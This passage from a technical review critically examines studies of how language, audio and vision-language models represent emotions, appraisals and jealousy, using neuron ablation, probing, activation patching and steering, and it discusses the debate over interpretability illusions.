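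Agreement across languages is harder to judge. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected neurons separately in eight languages. For most pairs of languages, the neurons selected in both made up less than 10% of those selected in either. Two random sets of this size would share only about 0.5% of their members, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. The neurons selected from English clips also had selective effects in French, German, Persian and Russian. Pooling evidence from all eight languages usually gave stronger effects than using any single language. The clips for each language came from a single collection, however, so differences between languages can't be separated from differences in speakers, recording conditions or acting.

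### Neurons shared between voices and faces

A speech clip contains both words and a tone of voice, and the experiments described so far don't show which of the two the neurons respond to. A character in *Friends*, for example, may reveal anger by what she says. Photographs of faces contain no words. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the contrast rule on face photographs and on podcast speech in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*. They studied three models that accept both, deleting the neurons found with one kind of input and testing the models on the other.

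| Neurons selected on | Tested on | Gemma 4 12B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faces | faces | −25.80 | −10.33 | −10.40 |
| speech | faces | −18.07 | −5.33 | −7.20 |
| speech | speech | −14.94 | −5.34 | −11.73 |
| faces | speech | −8.54 | −4.14 | −7.33 |

The numbers are self-effects in percentage points. Cross-effects range from −0.73 to +2.53, and random sets changed accuracy by at most about one point. Neurons from the other kind of input did half to four fifths as much damage as the input's own neurons, although the two sets overlap little. MiniCPM-o adds little to the speech results because it recognised only 27% of the speech emotions to begin with, compared with 20% for guessing.

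A neuron that matters for recognizing anger in both faces and voices can't be responding only to a lowered brow or a loud voice. It might represent anger regardless of whether the input is a face or a voice, but it could also help choose the answer, since both tasks use the same five labels. These shared neurons are more common in the middle and later layers, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues caution that the late ones may partly encode which answer to select.

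### The route from a picture to an emotional text

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, traced image information through the layers of vision-language models, mainly the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-4B. They collected pictures of people, animals, cartoon characters and emojis that showed happiness, sadness, anger or fear. They used an image generator to make a neutral version of each picture with the same subject, pose and background. They then gave the model either the emotional or the neutral picture, along with a bland sentence such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", and asked it to continue the text with emotion. They used another language model to extract emotion words from the continuation, and counted it as a hit if those words matched the picture.

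Like matched sentences, the twins keep the topic constant. The match isn't perfect, because the image generator also had instructions to remove tears, party hats and threatening weapons, so some pairs may differ in the situation as well as the expression.

To find the important layers, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations for the neutral twin from those for the emotional picture and averaged the differences over many of 250 pairs. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations changed the text most in layers 16 to 22, with a peak at layer 19, which they treat as the pivot. They then patched activations at three groups of tokens and found that the most effective group changed with depth:

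| Stage | Layers | Most effective place to patch | Gain in hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| adapt | 0 to 7 | image tokens | 15.0% |
| aggregate | 8 to 18 | text of the request | 16.2% |
| execute | 19 to 35 | last token | 17.3% |

Emotional information seems to move from the image to the words of the request, and then to the last token. Experiments at the last token alone would miss the middle step. But the patches don't establish that the stages are specific to emotion, as their names imply. Replacing the image tokens in an early layer is almost the same as showing the model the other picture, so any visible property might follow this route. Testing pairs of images that differ only in the colour of a coat, with a request to continue the text about clothing, would show whether any part of the route is specific to emotion.

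The researchers repeated the patching for a finer emotion by counting the word "hopeful" in the continuations. As before, the best place to patch moved from the image to the request to the last token, but in the middle stage the rates for the request and the last token barely differed (0.027 and 0.024).

### Testing the attention heads

Zhang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the emotion by measuring how closely the attention output at layer 19 and at the final layer, 35, aligned with the emotion's direction. They ran the neutral picture, pasted in one head's activation from the emotional picture, and calculated how much of the difference in alignment between the two pictures this restored. Few of the heads that mattered at layer 19 were shared by all four emotions, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. Most of the heads that mattered at layer 35 were shared by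 all four. They conclude that the model gathers emotional cues through specialised heads and writes the emotional text through general ones. Because the task was to write with emotion, the finding about general heads concerns expression more than inference.

They tested the heads directly only for anger. Knocking out the selected heads clearly reduced the hits, and restoring them in runs on neutral pictures brought the anger back. Doing the same with an equal number of random heads made hardly any difference. In a separate recognition test, the model had to describe the emotion of a person in a frame from a film or television series. Strengthening the top ten heads for each emotion raised the hit rate on one benchmark from 53.9% to 59.1%. Strengthening random heads raised it to 56.4%, nearly half the gain, so the selected heads had a modest advantage. Strengthening the selected neurons also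 raised the rate to 59.1%, compared with 55.0% for a random set.

### "Killing" before "angry"

Zhang and colleagues traced the inputs of these heads further back, to individual neurons. They report that neurons in the aggregation stage encode causes or situations, such as "killing", while those in the execution stage encode emotional states, such as "angry". If this held generally, it would be direct evidence that a model represents a situation before it represents the resulting emotion.

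The published evidence is one chart of anger neurons and two quoted words, one for each stage. The paper doesn't report how many neurons follow the pattern, or whether it appears for sadness, fear or happiness. The word "killing" is also ambiguous because it could refer to what made someone angry or to what an angry person is about to do. In a stronger test, people would sort the words for all the top neurons into causes and feelings without knowing which layer each word came from. If the "killing" neurons feed the "angry" ones, deleting the first group should also weaken the second. Researchers studying appraisals in text models look for such causes as separate variables they can change.

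### Emotions that are on display

Speech and pictures avoid one difficulty of text research, because a shout or a frown contains no emotion word for the model to copy. But a face or a voice can display the emotion, which leaves the model less to infer from the situation. A model that has learned what fear sounds like can recognise the housemate's victim as frightened from a recording of her scream, without any information about knives.

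Neurons found with displayed emotions may thus play no part in inferring an emotion from an event. This would be simple to test in Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, speech and images. A researcher could use images of faces to find fear neurons, then delete them while the model reads crowd-enVENT stories, with the answer options in random order. If accuracy fell for the knife story and other stories about fear, but not for stories about guilt or pride, the neurons would also help the model infer fear, or at least choose its label.

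## Appraisal directions and their effect on the inferred emotion

If a model infers "fear" from the knife story by evaluating the event, its activations should represent both the emotion and the evaluations that the event was unpleasant and that another person caused it. Tak and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B that represent such appraisals. They then shifted the activations along these directions to see whether the model would name a different emotion.

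### Reading the ratings from each layer

The crowd-enVENT writers rated each appraisal from 1 to 5, so an appraisal probe has to predict a number instead of a category. For appraisal $a$ and an activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the last token, the predicted rating is

$$\hat{r}_a = \mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_a$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{v}_a$ and the constant $b_a$ to bring the predictions close to the writers' ratings. Tak and colleagues trained a separate probe for each appraisal at each layer and measured $R^2$ on held-out stories. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ratings that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does only as well as always guessing the average rating.

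The scores were low in the early layers, rose until about layer 10 of 16, and then hardly changed for any appraisal. The emotion probes levelled off at the same layer. If the model evaluated the event first and then derived the emotion, one might expect the appraisals to become readable in earlier layers than the emotion, but they didn't. The model could still work in that order, because it could compute the appraisals and then the emotion at the words of the story and pass both to the last token together.

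The weights $\mathbf{v}_a$ have as many entries as the stream, so Tak and colleagues also treat them as the direction of the appraisal. They do the same for the emotions, using the weights $\mathbf{w}_e$ that the emotion classifier learned for each label.

### Similar directions early, unrelated ones at the end

To compare an appraisal with an emotion, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors:

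$$\mathrm{sim}(a,e) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_a^{\top}\mathbf{w}_e}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_e\rVert}$$

Tak and colleagues found similarities between appraisals and emotions that agreed with appraisal theory for pleasantness and other-agency (another person's responsibility for the event). These similarities were strongest in the early layers, began to weaken around layer 10, and were near zero in the last layer. The researchers suggest that appraisals provide a foundation for the emotions in the early layers, and that the two "decouple" as the network specialises.

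The similarity is strongest in early layers, where the appraisals are hardest to read, and disappears in later layers as they become easy to read. This can happen because cosine similarity doesn't depend on how well either probe works. Suppose the only usable information in an early layer is a faint trace of pleasant words. The probes for joy and pleasantness will both rely on it, so they will point the same way and both predict badly. In a later layer, the joy probe can also use information that separates joy from pride, which doesn't help predict pleasantness. If the joy probe's weights change from (1, 0) to (1, 3) while the pleasantness probe's weights stay at (1, 0), the similarity falls from 1 to 0.32, although neither probe has become worse. Strong similarity in early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has built emotions on appraisals there.

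Two concepts can remain related even when the similarity between their probe vectors is zero. If two entries of the residual stream always rise and fall together, a joy probe could read the first and a pleasantness probe the second, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, but the two scores are almost the same for every story. Something like this must happen in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, where both kinds of probe still work. Writers rated joyful events as pleasant, so the scores for joy and pleasantness must remain related there.

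The best direction for reading a variable may differ from the direction in which the activations move when that variable changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern. Probe weights are filters, and they can include entries that carry no information about the concept but help cancel noise in other entries. In a two-dimensional simulation with a known signal, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that a classifier's weights pointed away from the signal for this reason. In the example of the two linked entries, the filter for pleasantness is (0, 1), but a more pleasant story moves the stream along (1, 1).

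Filters can also be less stable than patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* retrained each of its probes on five different selections of questions and compared the two least similar versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, their median cosine similarity was 0.82 for the weight vectors and 0.99 for the difference between the two classes' average activations, which estimates the pattern. That study probed success on reasoning tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to appraisals. Shou and Guan, who adapted Tak and colleagues' method to jealousy, also started from differences between averages.

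### Isolating one appraisal

Appraisals overlap. A writer who blames someone else usually found the event unpleasant too, so adding the other-agency direction would probably also change the model's estimate of how pleasant the event was. Tak and colleagues therefore removed from each appraisal vector everything it shares with the others.

They put the other appraisal vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{V}_{-a}$. The part of $\mathbf{v}_a$ that some weighted sum of those columns can reproduce is its projection onto them, which the following matrix computes:

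$$\mathbf{P}_{-a} = \mathbf{V}_{-a}\big(\mathbf{V}_{-a}^{\top}\mathbf{V}_{-a}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{V}_{-a}^{\top}$$

Subtracting the projection leaves the unique part, $\mathbf{z}_a$. The researchers scale it to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength $\beta$, and add it to the stream:

$$\mathbf{z}_a = \mathbf{v}_a - \mathbf{P}_{-a}\mathbf{v}_a \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \beta\,\frac{\mathbf{z}_a}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_a\rVert}$$

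A positive $\beta$ promotes the appraisal and a negative $\beta$ demotes it. Because $\mathbf{z}_a$ is orthogonal to every other appraisal vector, the predicted ratings for the other appraisals stay the same. The predicted rating for $a$ changes by $\beta\lVert\mathbf{z}_a\rVert$.

In two dimensions, let pleasantness have the vector (3, 4) and other-agency the vector (0, 1). The second vector can reproduce (0, 4) of the first, so the unique part is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. Suppose the stream is at (1, 1) and $\beta$ is 2. The push moves it to (3, 1), with these effects (the emotion vectors are invented too):

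| Score | Vector | Before | After the isolated push | After a push along (3, 4) itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | (3, 4) | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Other-agency | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Joy | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Anger | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

The isolated push raises joy and leaves anger unchanged, so the model answers "joy". The push along the original vector makes the event more pleasant but also makes another person seem more responsible, and in this example the model answers "anger".

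A real anger vector would probably also include some unpleasantness. If it were (−1, 2) instead of (0, 1), the isolated push would lower anger from 1 to −1. The projection prevents changes only in the appraisals in the matrix, and emotions can still rise or fall.

Removing a vector's overlap with other appraisals can also remove too much. The dataset rates pleasantness and unpleasantness separately, and their vectors should be nearly opposite. If their cosine similarity were −0.99, removing the unpleasantness component from the pleasantness vector would leave only 14% of its length, and the remainder would point 82 degrees away from the original. Scaling would then stretch this remainder back to length 1. Tak and colleagues used a subset of the appraisals, so the meaning of their "pleasantness" push depends partly on whether that subset included both ratings.

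### Changing the emotion at layer 9

Tak and colleagues applied the pushes to the hidden state at each layer and recorded which of the thirteen labels the model chose for the stories. At layer 9, the results fitted appraisal theory well. The model chose joy and pride more often when pleasantness was promoted, and sadness, guilt and anger more often when it was demoted. Promoting other-agency increased the share of anger labels, while demoting it increased the share of guilt labels.

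They also changed two appraisals at once. For this they added the two vectors, with a minus sign for any appraisal they wanted to demote, and removed whatever the sum shared with the appraisals they wanted to hold fixed. Their charts and appendix give these results for layer 9 and its neighbours:

| | More other-agency | Less other-agency |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasantness | more joy | more pride, and no joy |
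| Less pleasantness | more anger | more guilt and fear, and no anger |

One passage in the main text attributes the change from joy to pride to promoting both appraisals. The chart's caption and the appendix contradict this, and their account makes better psychological sense, because people feel proud of what they themselves have done. Lowering other-agency doesn't specify who or what was responsible instead. It could be the writer, which fits guilt, or circumstances such as a storm, which may be why fear increased too. In another combination, making a pleasant event less predictable changed pride to surprise, and making an unpleasant one less predictable increased fear relative to anger.

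These combinations are the best evidence that the appraisal directions represent more than valence. Pride and joy are both pleasant, and guilt and anger are both unpleasant, so changing valence alone shouldn't switch the inferred emotion within either pair.

However, the formula for combining two appraisals separates them from the other appraisals but not from each other. With the vectors from the worked example, promoting pleasantness and demoting other-agency gives (3, 4) − (0, 1) = (3, 3). Adding this raises the score for other-agency instead of lowering it, because the pleasantness vector is longer and overlaps with the other-agency vector. The change from joy to pride suggests that the real vectors worked better, but isolating each appraisal before combining them would have removed the doubt.

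The experiment also lacks a comparison with random pushes of the same length. The researchers compared only the logits of the thirteen labels, so even a badly disrupted model would have given an emotion, and might have favoured one or two labels. General disruption is unlikely to explain the main results, because promoting and demoting an appraisal changed the answers in opposite and sensible ways, but it could account for part of the shift at high values of $\beta$. Tak and colleagues recommend testing steered models on standard language benchmarks for unintended damage.

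### Why the same push fails elsewhere

The pushes gave plausible results only in the middle layers. In the early layers, strongly promoting pleasantness could reduce joy and pride. In the late layers, the pushes had little effect.

Tak and colleagues give two explanations for the early failures. In the main text, they suggest that the middle layers overwrite the change. But if those layers had simply erased it, the model's answers would have stayed the same, and instead the distribution of emotions changed in the wrong way. In the appendix, they suggest that the appraisals don't yet have a well-formed linear structure in the early layers. This fits the low probe scores better and supports the suspicion that the strong similarities in those layers come from shared cues such as pleasant words. The size of the added vector could also matter, because vectors in the residual stream usually grow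 from layer to layer, so adding a vector of the same length causes a larger relative change in an early layer.

Tak and colleagues attribute the late failures to the near-zero similarity between appraisal and emotion directions. If two directions are at right angles, moving along one shouldn't change the other. That explains why a push along the probe's weights fails, but the model might still connect pleasantness to joy. In the example with two linked entries, a push along the filter (0, 1) leaves the joy score unchanged, while a push along the pattern (1, 1) raises it. Repeating the late interventions with differences between the average activations for pleasant and unpleasant stories would test whether the model makes this connection.

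The answer can still be changed in the late layers by adding a vector in a suitable direction. In a separate experiment, Tak and colleagues added an emotion's own vector $\mathbf{w}_e$ to three neighbouring layers at a time. This failed in the early layers but worked much better from layer 9 onwards, if $\beta$ was large enough.

### Does the model evaluate the event first?

The steering results would follow if Llama 3.2 1B first determined who was responsible and then inferred guilt or anger from that, but they would also follow if the appraisal directions were only mixtures of emotion directions.

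To see why, suppose the activations contain the emotion of each story and nothing further about its appraisals. Let $m_{a,e}$ be the average rating of appraisal $a$ among stories with emotion $e$. The best a probe can do is to recognise the emotion and predict its average rating. If the researcher fits both the appraisal probes and the emotion probes by least squares on the same stories, the weights then satisfy

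$$\mathbf{v}_a = \sum_e m_{a,e}\,\mathbf{w}_e$$

Up to sampling error, the vector for pleasantness would be a mixture of emotion vectors, with a lot of joy and pride and little sadness or guilt. Pushing along it would raise joy and pride relative to the other emotions, as the theory predicts, even though the model had never represented pleasantness itself. Removing the other appraisals leaves another mixture of the same emotion vectors, so pushing along what remains could also produce plausible results, including the change from joy to pride. Tak and colleagues trained a classifier for the emotions, so this account would hold only roughly for their probes. It also predicts more similarity in the last layer than they found. But it can explain the results at layer 9 using only the correlations in the dataset.

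Probing for differences within a single emotion would distinguish the two accounts. The fear stories include the one about the housemate with the knife and presumably others in which nobody was to blame. If a probe could predict the responsibility ratings of the fear stories alone from the activations, the stream would contain information about responsibility beyond the emotion label. The researchers could then steer along the direction the probe found.

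A direction that does represent an appraisal might still play no part in how the model infers the emotion. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes probing and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. But Tak and colleagues acknowledge that their appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions.

The claim that appraisals come first means that the event changes the appraisal, which then changes the emotion. Tak and colleagues kept the event fixed and changed the appraisal. Testing whether the appraisal mediates the event's effect on the emotion also requires changing the event while holding the appraisal fixed.

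Suppose the logit of "anger" minus the logit of "guilt" is −3 for "I crashed my car" and +3 for "My brother crashed my car". The researcher runs the second sentence again, but sets the activation's position along the other-agency direction to its value from the first sentence. If the difference falls to −3, the whole effect of changing the driver depends on that direction, and if it falls only to −1, the direction accounts for 4 of the 6 logits. If it stays at +3, the effect doesn't depend on that direction.

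This test can understate or overstate mediation. It would understate mediation if the researcher fixed the appraisal only at the last token of layer 9, because later attention sublayers can collect the information about the brother again. To prevent this, the researcher has to keep the value fixed in the later layers and at every position where the model stores it. The test would overstate mediation if the direction encoded "anger rather than guilt" instead of the appraisal, because fixing it would then fix the emotion itself.

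Asking the model a second question about the same sentences, such as who was responsible for the crash, could show whether an emotion direction has been mistaken for an appraisal direction. A true appraisal direction should influence both answers, while an emotion direction should influence only the emotion, unless the model infers the blame from the emotion. The researcher would have to intervene at the words of the story, before the question, because the state at the end of the prompt depends on what the model has to answer.

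*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for appraisal reasoning, includes a simpler test that needs no access to the activations. It changes the appraisal reasoning given to a model with a text and compares the resulting changes in the model's emotion ratings with changes in human ratings. Agreement was strongest for appraisals of whether the event mattered to the person and whether it suited their goals. Llama and PsyLLM predicted negative emotions reasonably well but were less sensitive to the changes than Claude, GPT and Qwen. A model can thus name emotions correctly without responding to appraisals as people do. The test also supplies the appraisal in writing, which makes the task easier than having the model appraise the event itself.

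### Can a single direction mislead?

Holding an appraisal fixed means patching one direction of the residual stream and leaving the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such patches can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit is disconnected because the output doesn't use it. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0, so the output always equals the third unit's value.

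Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch divides this difference equally between the first and second units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as in the run on 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The difference came from the disconnected first unit and reached the output through the dormant second unit.

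Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by removing the part of the direction that does not affect the next step of the network, then checking whether the patch still works. They optimised a direction in the feed-forward units of layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after the removal. Patching all the units in that sublayer increased the difference by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the difference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% after a similar removal.

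Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop this way of optimising directions, deny in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the results are illusions. They regard them as discoveries about how networks distribute information over many units, and point out that natural activations also vary in ways that do not affect the next step. By their calculation, even the third unit of the small network fails the test, although it plainly carries the signal. When they remove the part of its direction that does not affect the next step, (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

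This calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length, but a patch along a line normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test, but so does the misleading direction. Wu and colleagues say that correcting the length would increase the loss, which is wrong for this network. Both directions pass because the network has only one output, so its last step depends on only one line, and both directions reduce to that line. This small network can illustrate how a misleading patch works, but we can't use it to check whether the test detects one.

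On GPT-2, the two groups agree about most of the facts. Wu and colleagues also found that the feed-forward direction changed the answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They conclude from the 4% that the search failed, so nobody should have claimed to find the information there. They add that a percentage reduction can be large when almost nothing has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. That is true, but the average logit difference in this task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Halving that is a substantial effect for one component, as Makelov and colleagues had already argued.

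Makelov and colleagues also report finding an effective direction after replacing the sublayer's weights with random numbers. This is evidence against the view that every effective direction reveals something the network has learned. Wu and colleagues have the better argument about a second experiment, on factual knowledge. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues optimised each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may just produce one desired answer.

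This problem is less likely to affect Tak and colleagues' results, partly because they intervened in the residual stream, where a signal from earlier layers can bypass a patch only through later attention to other positions. They also fitted their directions to the writers' ratings instead of optimising them to change the answer. Giving weight to a dormant entry that never varies with the ratings doesn't improve a probe's fit, but it can help an optimised direction change the output.

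Steering, like ablation, may put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention, including patches along a difference of averages. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model's answers were as expected. Grant and colleagues consider this shift harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates hidden pathways, in which case the expected answer can come from a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary text.

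Researchers could choose and report how far they push activations along an appraisal direction as a change in the predicted rating, in points on the writers' own scale. This would give them a simple first check on whether the steered activations resemble those of a real story. Raising the predicted pleasantness of the knife story from 1 to 4 gives a rating that real stories have, but 9 is off the scale. Staying on the scale isn't sufficient, because the residual stream could still be unusual in other ways, so researchers would also have to compare the steered activations with those of stories that writers rated 4.

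## Changing one ingredient of an emotion: rivalry, personal relevance and blame

Pleasantness and responsibility help distinguish many emotions, but jealousy depends on narrower conditions. Someone else has to do better, usually at something the jealous person cares about. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, looked for these two ingredients in eight models and changed each ingredient separately. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included two from Llama, three from Qwen 2.5 and three from Gemma 3.

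Jealousy here means the feeling of being outdone by a peer, which many people would call envy, not the fear of losing a partner. The first ingredient, superiority, is the other person's success where the protagonist has failed. The second, relevance, is how much the activity matters to the protagonist's sense of identity. As a placebo, the researchers also extracted a direction for the day of the week, which should have no effect on jealousy.

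### From paired stories to directions

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 200 pairs of short stories for each ingredient, for the weekday and for jealousy itself. In one pair for superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show. The next singer amazes the audience in one version and forgets the words in the other. The weekday pairs contrasted Tuesday with Thursday, because earlier research suggested that neither day affects mood much. Two researchers checked the pairs.

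For superiority, the prompt asked whether the other person's advantage was "High" or "Low" and stopped just before the answer. Shou and Guan discarded any pair that the model itself would have answered wrongly. At each layer, they then averaged the difference between the two states at the last token over the $N$ remaining pairs:

$$\mathbf{v}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{i,\text{high}} - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{i,\text{low}}\right)$$

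They scaled the directions to length 1 and removed the overlap between the superiority, relevance and weekday directions, using the same projection that Tak and colleagues had applied to appraisals.

To test a direction, the researchers checked how often the "high" story of a held-out pair lay further along it than the "low" story. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle ones and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers of all eight models. We learn little from the near-perfect later scores, because the researchers had kept only pairs that the model answers correctly, and the model's state just before it answers has to contain that answer. The steering experiments are a more useful guide to where the ingredients are. In Gemma 3 12B, steering worked reliably from layer 23 of 48 onwards, and best at layer 23.

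Some factors also reached high accuracy in very early layers. Directions from those layers did poorly when applied to later layers, so Shou and Guan warn that the early peaks may reflect superficial cues such as sentence length. The warning is sensible, but this test isn't conclusive. A network can represent the same information along different directions in different layers, so an early direction could fail in later layers even if it did represent superiority. A better test would apply the direction at its own layer to stories with a different structure.

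### A sum or a product?

Shou and Guan then used a second set of stories that combines the factors in every possible way. The protagonist always fails. In one story, you have dreamt for four years of becoming your college team's best pitcher, but you learn that you will stay on the bench while your teammate Mike gets the position. In another, you joined the team only for the course credits, and you learn that neither you nor Mike has made it.

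The researchers measured how far each story's activation lay along the four directions, standardised these scores, and fitted a regression at each layer:

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{jealousy}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S\,\tilde{s}_{\text{superiority}} + \beta_R\,\tilde{s}_{\text{relevance}} + \beta_W\,\tilde{s}_{\text{weekday}}$$

Superiority and relevance had clearly positive weights, and the weekday's weight was close to zero. The paper shows the weights only as charts and colours, without their values. From the middle layers onwards, relevance gained weight relative to superiority, and by the final layers it had overtaken or nearly overtaken it. Shou and Guan conclude that superiority triggers jealousy and relevance multiplies it, as they believe happens in people.

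Shou and Guan's regression can't show that relevance multiplies the effect of superiority, because it only adds the two effects. To represent multiplication, the equation would need a further term, $\beta_{SR}\,\tilde{s}_{\text{superiority}}\,\tilde{s}_{\text{relevance}}$, which would make the effect of relevance depend on whether a rival has succeeded. Shou and Guan did not include this term, and they report no other measurement of an interaction. Their abstract describes jealousy as a linear combination of the two factors, not as their product.

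The multiplication comes from the labels. Nobody rated how jealous the protagonists would be. The researchers assigned each story a score from 1 to 5 by a fixed rule, shown here with the closest fit that a sum can achieve if all four kinds of story are equally common:

| Rival succeeds | Activity matters to you | Assigned jealousy | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | 4.25 |
| yes | no | 2 | 2.75 |
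| no | yes | 1 | 1.75 |
| no | no | 1 | 0.25 |

Under the rule, relevance adds 3 points if the rival succeeds and nothing otherwise. An additive fit has to add 1.5 points in both cases, yet it still explains 79% of the variation in the labels. A good additive fit is therefore possible even when the interaction is strong. Shou and Guan report a strong correlation between the models' jealousy scores and the "ground truth", but this is only a correlation with the rule.

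For these labels, the standardised weights would be 0.76 for superiority and 0.46 for relevance, whereas relevance usually had the larger weight in the models' final layers. The comparison is loose because the regression predicts one score from other scores of the same activation, not from the facts of the story. An interaction could therefore be hidden in the predictors. If the relevance score rises only when a rival succeeds, a plain sum will fit well even though the two facts combine by multiplication.

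The existing stories would be enough for a direct test. Let $J_{11}$ be the average jealousy score when the rival succeeds and the activity matters, $J_{10}$ the average when the rival succeeds and it doesn't matter, and so on. The interaction is

$$I = (J_{11} - J_{10}) - (J_{01} - J_{00})$$

The interaction is zero if the effects of the ingredients add up, and it is 3 when calculated from the assigned labels. The score should be continuous, such as the position along the jealousy direction, because a rating that can't go below 1 could produce an apparent interaction by itself.

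The evidence on people is also mixed. Shou and Guan cite a 1984 experiment by Peter Salovey and Judith Rodin, who found a significant interaction between bad feedback, a similar rival and a relevant field, which supports a non-additive account. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which average envy rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when a superior person excelled in an irrelevant field, and to 4.0 when the field was relevant. Without a figure for a relevant field with no superior person, these averages are as consistent with adding the two factors as with multiplying them.

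### Steering jealousy up and down

Shou and Guan then added each isolated direction to the activations, one layer at a time, while the model rated stories labeled 1 or 2 for jealousy, and subtracted it for stories labeled 5. They kept only stories for which the model's unsteered rating roughly agreed with the label. The added vector had length 15 in the Llama and Qwen models and 3,000 in the Gemma models, whose activations are much larger.

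Steering along superiority and relevance changed the ratings in the intended directions, most reliably in the middle-to-late layers. Steering along the weekday had almost no effect or slightly lowered them. In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers also removed each direction at layer 23, which clearly lowered the jealousy rating. The result therefore depends less on choosing the right steering strength, at least in that model.

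Subtracting superiority worked slightly better than subtracting relevance, while adding relevance worked slightly better than adding superiority. Shou and Guan regard both differences as support for their trigger and multiplier, but the rule behind their labels predicts only the first. Taking away the rival's success should lower jealousy from 5 to 1, and taking away relevance should lower it only to 2. For the low-jealousy stories, the rule predicts these increases:

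| Story before steering | Make the rival succeed | Make the activity matter |
|---|---|---|
| rival succeeds, activity doesn't matter | 0 | +3 |
| rival fails, activity matters | +4 | 0 |
| rival fails, activity doesn't matter | +1 | 0 |

If the three kinds of story are equally common, making the rival succeed should raise jealousy by 1.7 points on average, and making the activity matter should raise it by 1 point. Instead, making the activity matter had the larger effect. This doesn't refute the multiplier account, because steering doesn't cleanly turn an ingredient on or off, and the filtered stories may not be evenly mixed. But the results would be easy to report separately for each kind of story. If relevance only multiplies, adding it should not change jealousy in stories where Mike also stays on the bench.

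### What a weekday can rule out

The weekday placebo shows that not every direction extracted this way and applied at this strength makes a model report more jealousy. This check is useful because Tak and colleagues had no such comparison for their appraisals. But a weekday differs from the other two factors in other ways besides being irrelevant to jealousy.

The superiority direction is the average difference between states that precede "High" and states that precede "Low", so it probably contains a component for the answer itself. If the prompts for relevance and jealousy used the same two words (the paper prints only the superiority prompt), all three directions would share that component. The placebo direction would lack it, because it is about weekdays, which can't be high or low. Adding the component for "High" might then raise a model's rating of anything, including jealousy.

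Removing the overlap between the factors would not fully eliminate a component that stands for the answer "High". Suppose this component is the first of three entries, and the vectors are (1, 1, 0) for superiority and (1, 0, 1) for relevance. The projection subtracts half of the superiority vector from the relevance vector and leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still has half of the "High" component. A placebo question with the same answers, such as whether the room was large or the weather warm, would test for this effect.

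Relevance may also strengthen emotions other than jealousy. The protagonist fails in every story, and a failure that matters should also cause more disappointment and shame. Shou and Guan measured only jealousy. If they had also asked about disappointment, they could have tested whether relevance strengthens unpleasant emotions generally while superiority is more specific to jealousy.

The experiments measured the jealousy that a model attributes to the protagonist of a story. They don't support the paper's suggestion that its directions could be used to detect a model that secretly envies its user.

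### Changing the appraisal in the text

Other researchers change an appraisal in the text and look only at the model's answers. They can't tell where the model uses the appraisal, but they avoid artificial activations and can test models without access to their internals.

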